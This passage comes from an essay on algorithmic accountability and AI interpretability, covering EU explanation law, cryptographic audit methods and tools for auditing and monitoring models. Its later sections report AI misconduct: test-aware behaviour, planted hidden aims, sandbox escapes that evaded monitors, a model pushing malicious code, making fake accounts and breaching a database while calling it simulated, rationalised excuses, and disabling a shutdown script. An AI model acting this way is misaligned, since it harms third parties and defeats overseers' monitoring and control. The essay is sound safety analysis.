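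To give a system-level justification, the department would have to say how the developers defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used as examples, and whether they looked for support for other terrorist groups. It would also have to say how the tool affected different nationalities, and how many students it was prepared to expel by mistake to catch one sympathiser. Journalists, members of Congress and voters could argue about the answers without technical training. But a department that won't show a student the evidence against her is unlikely to volunteer answers to harder questions. Pamuk shows what citizens should ask for, but they need a court or legislature that can make officials answer.

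Officials did answer for the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic forced the government to cancel the exams. A-levels are the school-leaving exams that universities use to select students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools lost the most, because the algorithm tied their grades to the results of earlier students at their school. It relied more on teachers' predictions where classes were small, which favoured private schools.

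The A-levels algorithm used no machine learning, but Pamuk finds it useful for comparing the three kinds of explanation. With a counterfactual explanation, good students at struggling schools would have been told to work even harder. A list of variables and weights would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether it should. The most effective explanations linked Ofqual's aim of preventing grade inflation to the schools that suffered as a result. The public could then see that particular choices had produced the pattern, and who had made them. Protests followed, ministers restored the teachers' grades, and the head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education left their posts. Pamuk argues that the algorithm broke no law and would have passed Lazar's tests. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by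 race, sex, age or religion.

Pamuk may give the explanations too much credit. Each student could compare her grade with the one she had expected, and thousands of others received theirs on the same day, so they knew something had gone wrong before they knew why. The explanations helped them show that the cause was a policy and not a series of accidents. Most people judged by an algorithm can't make these comparisons. A rejected loan applicant doesn't know what score she deserved and is unlikely to meet others the bank turned down.

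### Seeing a system without controlling it

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) question the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to control it. An organisation can publish so much material that nobody finds the important part. A system can change after inspectors examine it. And if people learn of wrongdoing but have no power to stop it, they may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions around a system as well as looking inside it.

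A child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrates the difference. It gives each child referred to the county a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate the family. As Pamuk describes, the county was unusually open. It published much of its data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the staff at work. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Another group found racial disparities in the scores, which staff had reduced by distrusting the tool. The writer Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool discriminated against the poor.

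Pamuk complains that this remained a debate among experts. The county never defended its goals and compromises in a public forum that could reach the families most affected. In Bovens's terms, it gave a very full account, but no forum with any power over it passed judgement. The openness still helped, because without it researchers might never have discovered that the staff were correcting the tool. A county that relied only on the favourable evaluations might have told its staff to trust the scores more.

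### Checking that officials followed the rules

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017) show that outsiders can check whether an agency followed its rules without seeing the rules. This could help when an agency has a good reason to keep its rules secret, such as preventing tax evaders from learning how to avoid an audit.

The method relies on two tools from cryptography. One is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before it makes any decisions, the agency publishes

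c = H(f, r)

where f is its decision rule, r is a long random number that it keeps secret, and H is a function that turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from c to the rule, and the agency can't feasibly find a different rule that produces the same c. The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. When the agency decides about someone with data x and reaches result y, it gives her a proof that the rule in the envelope, applied to x, produces y. If a judge later needs to see the rule, the agency hands over f and r, and the judge recalculates c to confirm that this is the rule the agency committed to.

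A lottery needs an extra safeguard. An agency that allocates visas by random draw could try one random number after another until its favourites won. Kroll and colleagues would therefore require the agency to commit to a number in advance and combine it with a second number that the agency does not control.

These proofs would expose an official who made secret exceptions, changed the rule partway through or made up a more acceptable rule to show the judge. They can't show that the rule is fair or that the data are correct. A bank could prove that it had applied its formula correctly to an applicant even if someone had recorded one of her on-time payments as missed. But the proof would refer to her data, so if the bank also showed her those data, she could spot the error without seeing the formula. Citizens or their representatives would still have to decide whether the rule was acceptable,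 so someone outside the agency has to read it.

### Houston and Minab

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with scores from a private company, SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had contributed to students' test results. The district used low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers, but SAS kept its software secret and the district did not check the calculations. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. It allowed them to go to trial on the claim that this violated their right to due process.

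Even if a teacher had found a mistake, correcting it would have been difficult because each score depended on the others. The district said that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. So a teacher with proof that SAS had applied its formula correctly would still have had to rely on data about her colleagues' students, which she could not check.

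The court said that the proper remedy would be to stop the district from making such decisions with an algorithm that nobody could check. It did not suggest that SAS should reveal its secrets. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on unverified scores. The teachers' case rested on their being unable to find out how the software worked, so demanding that understanding protected them even though they never got it.

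In Houston, everyone knew that the scores could cost teachers their jobs, and the dispute was about how SAS had calculated them. But when an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, the public did not know whether AI had played any part. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

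Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

To settle this, investigators need records of who put the school on the target list, what the software showed them, how old the images were, who approved the strike and how long they had to consider it. Even a complete account of how Claude works would not settle it. If the records show that an AI system recommended the school as a target, the reason will matter, and investigators may then need to know how the system works. But the model's inner workings will hardly matter if the records show that an analyst relied on an old map.

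Lazar accepts that armed forces that use AI can't explain their methods to an enemy. He argues that they must explain them to elected representatives in a secure setting, and that this duty is as strong as any other. American legislators would therefore have a claim to the records. But the children's families are not members of the political community in whose name the US military acts, so his argument gives them no claim. If they are owed an answer, as most people would surely think, it must be for some other reason.

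### European law on explanations

European law gives people a right to have some automated decisions explained. The leading case, the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score indicating very good credit and said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

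An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had told her nothing more. She went back to court, where an expert advised the judges that she would need the agency's formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check them against. The judges then asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required.

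The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions, mainly so that they can state their view and contest the result. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse. The Court added that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

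If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that an Austrian law that generally put trade secrets first was incompatible with the GDPR.

The company must describe what it "actually applied", which rules out a neat but false explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet produced two conflicting assessments, it must explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list of what the woman would need to check the explanation herself. Where a company invokes trade secrets, a regulator or judge may have to do the checking. The procedure is also slow. In this dispute over a phone contract, more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the European one.

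The GDPR right applies only to decisions that a company makes entirely by automated means. The AI Act's *Article 86* also covers decisions that people help make, provided they rely on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as one reason for the legislation that it may be hard to tell whether a system treated someone unfairly when nobody can find out why it made a decision.

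| | GDPR, as the Court interprets it | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the system |
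| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Formally applicable, but probably of no practical use until December 2027 |

Article 86 of the AI Act would let people learn what part AI played in a decision. A loan applicant, for example, could find out whether her score determined the outcome or the clerk merely glanced at it. A similar question about AI's role arose after Minab, but the Act does not apply to military systems.

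She will probably have to wait. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Most of the AI Act was due to apply six days later. The Omnibus left Article 86 unchanged, so the right formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk were postponed until 2 December 2027 because, lawmakers said, technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

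An applicant could argue that she can already use Article 86 because the Act lists credit scoring. Her bank could reply that the list has no legal effect until the classification rules apply. The bank's argument seems stronger, because those rules make a listed system high-risk.

Even after that date, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private bank that keeps its old model unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86 indefinitely, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

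### Would a lawful explanation reveal a wrong decision?

A company can obey these laws and still leave a wrong decision undiscovered. The hypothetical bank that recorded a timely payment as missed could simply tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £52,500. That explanation may well satisfy the Court, but it would not lead her to the mistake. The Court treats checking one's data as a separate part of the right of access, so she would also have to think to ask for her file.

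More invented numbers illustrate how much such letters might achieve. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them because a payment was wrongly recorded as missed. If each letter mentions one of three possible changes at random, about seven of the 20 letters will mention the missed payment. If one in ten of those seven people complains, the bank will probably hear of no more than one mistake. If every letter listed all three changes, the same complaint rate would produce about two complaints. If free advisers of the kind Vredenburgh proposes also persuaded half of the 20 to follow up, there would be ten complaints.

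A regulator could instead take 100 of the refusals at random and compare the bank's records with the customers' own. It would find about two mistakes, estimate from them how common mistakes were, and could then order the bank to recheck the rest. This works better than the letters unless customers get help using them. But the regulator still depends on the customers for the records that show who paid.

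A decision can also be wrong because it follows a bad rule. To address such cases, Kolářová and Schmude propose that decision subjects should receive justifications, but European law doesn't clearly require them. The Court, following official guidelines, asks companies for the rationale behind a decision or the criteria they relied on, so a company can name its criteria without defending them.

Discrimination is even harder to detect from a letter. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) proposes that explanations are valuable to people to the extent that they provide evidence that a decision was unfair. It recommends telling people which things within their control would have changed the result, and which irrelevant characteristics, such as race, would not have. This would give an applicant more than the Court requires. But as Lazar points out, models are good at inferring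 race from other data. A bank could truthfully tell a Black applicant that changing her recorded race would have made no difference, while its model marked down everyone in her neighbourhood. Somebody would have to compare many applicants' results to discover that, and neither the GDPR nor Article 86 entitles her to see anyone else's.

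## How does looking inside a model help make it safe?

A regulator can learn a lot about a bank's model from the results of past applicants, because next year's applicants will probably resemble them. Developers can learn less from testing an AI agent, a language model that carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. Once released, the agent may meet situations that no test covered, and it may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

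Suppose two agents each pass 1,000 safety tests, but one avoids harming people whether or not it suspects a test, and the other only when it does. If the tests were a random sample of real tasks, we could be 95% confident that each agent misbehaves less than about three times in a thousand, since an agent that misbehaves in a proportion p of cases passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. But this calculation doesn't cover tasks on which the second agent doesn't suspect a test, so even a million more tests of the same kind wouldn't tell the two apart.

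Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it reliably acts as intended. This makes good results hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than the older Claude Mythos 5 when researchers re-created a security incident it had caused. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

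Interpretability researchers hope to tell such models apart by examining their activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. If an agent acts differently when it suspects a test, some of those numbers must differ too. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Looking inside a model might help with all three, and with predicting what it will learn from training.

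### Finding hidden aims before release

One way to test an audit is to plant an aim in a model and see whether people who haven't been told about it can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would reward, even if users would not want it, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

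The successful teams could both examine the model's internals and search its training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much examining the internals helped. The training data contained documents that the researchers had written to give the model its aim. If an aim arose by accident from ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find.

Outsiders can sometimes find a model's planted goals without examining its activations. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, wrote in 2026 that people can usually find hidden goals that a model is aware of, either by looking inside it or with a "prefill attack". In a prefill attack, the tester writes the start of the model's answer, such as an admission that it has a secret goal, and lets the model continue. Taylor also warned that auditors may be "playing on easy-mode today", because more capable models could resist them better.

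Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked inside the model to check whether its good behaviour in safety tests depended on recognising them as tests. The model often did recognise them, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Researchers found activation patterns associated with this recognition, suppressed them, and repeated the tests. Measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Black-box testers can try to make their tests more realistic, but they cannot reduce the model's suspicion without changing the test itself.

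Even so, the 8% rate is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the auditors chose difficult situations and interfering with a model's activations can disrupt its other behaviour. They also need to suppress unrelated patterns to check that the interference itself didn't cause the increase. The result still shows that the model's perfect score of zero depended partly on its recognising the tests.

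Auditors can also miss a problem because they never create the situation that triggers it. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits gave no warning of the misconduct Claude Mythos 5 later committed in a cybersecurity exercise. The company had never tested the model on an exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Access to the model's activations would not have solved this problem, because researchers can study only the activations a model produces in the situations they give it.

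### Watching for misconduct that a model does not put into words

Once a model is in use, developers often have a second model monitor its actions, its written reasoning or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In a later study, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. Developers have little need to decode a model's activations as long as it plans its misconduct in plain English.

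By December 2026, however, written reasoning had become less revealing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study did not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

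AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so watching actions is still useful.

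Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this decline as a reason why Anthropic urgently needs monitors that inspect activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from cases they have already labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, and use them to fit a formula:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at some point in the model, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor adds little computation because the model already computes h.

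A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a more ambitious tool that tries to split a model's activity into readable parts. It describes h as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "refusal".

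Many researchers hoped that probes built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar cases, because they would rely on meaningful concepts rather than accidents of the training examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by building probes to detect harmful requests (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). The probes that used SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes, especially on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. This is less surprising given that an SAE computes its features from h. The features can't contain information that h lacks, and they lose some of the information in h because the sum only approximates it.

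SAEs can still help when researchers don't know what they are looking for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, which don't exist for an aim that nobody has discovered yet. Some teams in Anthropic's planted-aim exercise used SAEs to explore in this way. The DeepMind team nevertheless moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical problems with measurable results, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers still disagree about how completely they need to understand a model to make it safe.

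Noise also affects the Jacobian lens, a tool Anthropic introduced in 2026 to read out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The lens could be useful for models that solve problems without writing down their steps. To build it, researchers average measurements from many positions in a text, but some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

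A monitor also has to be very accurate when misconduct is rare. Suppose that 100 of an agent's next million actions will be misconduct, and a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms along with 90 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. Developers can still use such a probe to decide which actions deserve a check that takes more time and resources, but they can't treat each alarm as proof of misconduct.

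### Tracing the cause of an incident

Researchers have had some success in explaining small, repeatable behaviours by looking inside models. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model had lost track of the right answer or still had it and was failing to give it.

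The explanation involves attention, the process by which a language model decides which earlier parts of a text to draw on. For each earlier position, it computes a score,

score = q · k

where q (the query) comes from the current position and k (the key) comes from the earlier one. If researchers split q and k into features, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features. Some pairs raise it and others lower it. Goel and her colleagues found that a "refusal" feature in the query and "harm detection" features in the key lowered the score of the correct answer, so the parts of the model that normally pick out that answer no longer attended to it.

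They then suppressed the refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. This is strong evidence that they had found a cause, because changing one thing inside the model recovered most of the lost answers. But the model was small by 2026 standards, the questions were short, and the researchers could repeat the behaviour as often as they liked. An incident happens only once and may involve many hours of work by a much larger model.

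AISI had such an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a common cybersecurity exercise. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

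Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, learned a lot by re-creating the exercise and questioning the model. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. None of these findings required access to activations.

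Anthropic combined both approaches when it investigated separate incidents in its own tests. In one, a misconfiguration gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, although its instructions said it had none. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 outside computers installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation throughout the incident.

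Anthropic at first largely accepted these statements and described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. One reason was that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of the model's actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment after about 1% of its actions.

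In the most informative experiments, researchers replayed a model's run from just before a harmful action, changing the evidence it saw and letting it continue many times. They did the same for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. The table shows how often each model went ahead, including runs in which Opus 4.7 only read pages or data.

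| Model | What researchers added | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live and on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
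| Opus 4.7 | A note from the user forbidding access | 0% |

Both models attacked real systems, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and assumed that it had permission, so evidence that it lacked permission usually stopped it. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but didn't make the model less likely to go ahead. Mythos 5 seems to have continued partly because it had already started. Reminding it of the permitted targets immediately before its next action stopped it 90% of the time, but reminding it three turns earlier stopped it only 40% of the time. A developer who saw only the attacks might try to fix both models in the same way.

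Replays could not show whether Mythos 5 had registered that the internet was real while writing that it was simulated, so Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns a set of activations into a paragraph of English. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the NLA described something as real. For example, when Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, the NLA described a real one.

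Anthropic also compared activations with those that usually come just before words such as "probably" and "perhaps". It found a resemblance at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not express, but the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and NLA descriptions sometimes contain made-up claims. The 19% is weaker evidence the more often an NLA would produce such descriptions for a model that had no doubts.

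The evidence that models knowingly made excuses is weaker still. Researchers asked an unreleased model involved in another incident whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. NLAs repeatedly described 10 of these 210 answers as rationalisations, and researchers found no reliable sign of this in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But only 15 of the 225 answers ended without the model carrying on. If the comparison rested on those alone, there would be a 48% chance of finding no rationalisations even if they were just as common there.

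Anthropic calls the evidence from Mythos 5's internals inconclusive on its own. It places most trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, which researchers have more experience interpreting. Its main conclusions, that the models interpreted evidence in a biased way and were reckless, would probably be the same without the NLAs. The internal evidence matters more for designing monitors. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review written reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation led them to classify it as posing no risk to anyone. A monitor that read the model's activations might have caught the incident if those activations did represent the systems as real. But Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, so the company already had another defence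 in this case.

### Predicting how training will carry over

Developers train a model on a limited set of situations and hope that what it learns will carry over to others. An agent rewarded for behaving well in tests could learn to avoid harming people in general, or only while it is being tested. Developers would like to know which it has learned before anyone relies on it, and ideally to predict this before they spend money on the training.

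Runjin Chen and colleagues reported some progress in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They compared a model's activations when it had instructions to show a trait, such as flattery, with its activations when it had instructions to avoid it. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, v, that represents the trait. They could then calculate how far a set of training examples would push the model in that direction:

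push = average of [h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v

Here h is the model's average activation over an answer to the same question, and v has length one. If the training answers lie further along v than the model's own answers, training on them should strengthen the trait. Chen and colleagues found that this calculation predicted quite well how much models would change, and that it picked out some harmful examples that a language model had missed when checking the text. Developers could use it to remove such examples before training.

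The method has been most convincing for small models and for traits that researchers named in advance. Nobody had defined a direction for "treats evidence of a real system as evidence of a simulation" before Mythos 5 reasoned this way. Anthropic later searched the model's training for the source of this biased reasoning but could not find a single cause. It did find examples in the training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward such reasoning.

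The effects of training meant to improve a model's behaviour are also hard to predict. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training made the biased reasoning less common in an evaluation that the model had not trained on. This is useful evidence about how the training generalized, but it comes from testing the model's behaviour after training, so it depends on how closely the test resembles the situations the model will meet.

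## Does safety need full understanding or only partial tools?

Anthropic's auditors suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested without knowing how most of the model worked. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to build more partial tools of this kind or try to understand whole models. Most value understanding because it might make AI safer, but they differ on whether research should have to show a benefit on today's models or whether understanding is a foundation for uses nobody can predict.

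### The case for full understanding

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), blames many of the dangers of AI on people's ignorance of how it works. A programmer writes the lines that a video game character speaks, but nobody wrote the part of a language model that prefers one word to another. Developers therefore struggle to rule out harmful behaviour they have never seen, and they can discover the tricks that make a model reveal dangerous information only by trying them. Amodei thinks this ignorance also prolongs the debate about AI risk. Some people find it obvious that training could produce deceitful, power-seeking systems and others find the idea laughable, and nobody can settle the matter by observing a model as it thinks about deceiving people or seeking power.

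Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably detect a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie. Developers would scan a model, treat the fault with more training and then scan again. In April 2025 he bet that this would be possible within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean it had found about 3% at best.

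Still, Amodei says that even partial progress in interpretability is useful, because each advance helps developers diagnose more problems. He also thinks people "deserve to understand" their creations before those creations transform their lives, which is a reason to pursue interpretability that doesn't depend on safety.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes a purer case for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His first argument is that knowing a model's mechanism can help researchers tell apart explanations that fit the same behaviour. A programmer looking for a bug can make the program print a few values, but each run reveals little and can mislead her. A debugger lets her inspect the program's internal state, where she may notice several wrong assumptions she had made without realising. Gao thinks researchers need something similar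 to tell whether a model is scheming, meaning that it only pretends to share its developers' aims.

He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better tell when it will stop working. Someone who fixes a program by switching settings until the error disappears doesn't know what might bring it back. Similarly, the procedure used in the Sonnet 4.5 audit might do nothing to a later model that represented its suspicion of tests differently, and the auditors would again see a perfect score. They would then have to work out whether the model was well behaved or the procedure had failed.

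Gao admits that nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure their progress towards it. For example, they can write explanations of when a model's features become active, replace the real activations with the ones those explanations predict, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far, so researchers have to use easier ones.

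There has been progress by those easier measures. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this by training new models to be easier to read rather than by explaining an existing one. Gao hopes this work could lead to a readable equivalent of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and that studying it would show researchers how to make a readable GPT-2.

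One commenter on Gao's essay replied that full understanding is unattainable if it means that some person can answer any question about a model, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any human can hold. The person could look up the relevant parts for each question, but would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. This is hard in practice, partly because when researchers disable one component of a network, others sometimes take over its work. Gao could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain, but the commenter wondered why anyone would then call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic.

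Nobody can hold the whole design of an airliner in their head, but engineers understand airliners well enough to trust them because the designers divided the aircraft into parts with known connections. A brake specialist, for example, can mostly ignore the galley. Ordinary training doesn't divide a neural network so neatly. Full understanding may therefore depend less on human memory than on whether researchers can find such divisions in a network, or train networks that have them, as Gao is trying to do.

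Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a limit of partial tools. If developers keep adjusting a model until an alarm stops, the model may merely get better at hiding its misconduct. Researchers who knew what caused the alarm could correct that instead.

### Judging research by what it can do

Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now start from a safety goal that matters for future AI and choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had got closer to the goal.

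They adopted this rule after spending most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first they measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations, but in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls learning little from the first six months. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what a small improvement to an imperfect one was good for. The team learned much more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

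Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, because the method was so simple. Researchers told the model in one prompt that it was in a test and in another that it was talking to a real user, compared its activations, then subtracted the difference. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through math problems on a computer and was warned that the computer would shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it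 always complied.

This is good evidence that confusion caused the behaviour, but it also shows the gap that Gao wants to fill. A model that wanted to avoid shutdown might also have complied with a clear order if it expected trouble for openly defying it. The researchers could discount that possibility because the model's written reasoning gave a simpler explanation. They would have less evidence from a newer model that writes down less of its reasoning.

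Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test made up of such cases and miss every subtler deception. The team recommends constantly looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal. But to do that well, researchers need some idea of how models deceive, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

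### Finding deception and ruling it out

Nanda had already argued in 2025, in response to Amodei's essay, that interpretability will not reliably detect deception in very advanced AI. He used to believe it would, because a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its own thoughts seems much harder. He came to think that this argument includes the flaws of judging models by their behaviour but leaves out the equally serious flaws of interpretability. Current tools miss things, researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check their findings against, and a clever model might learn to make its activations harder to read.

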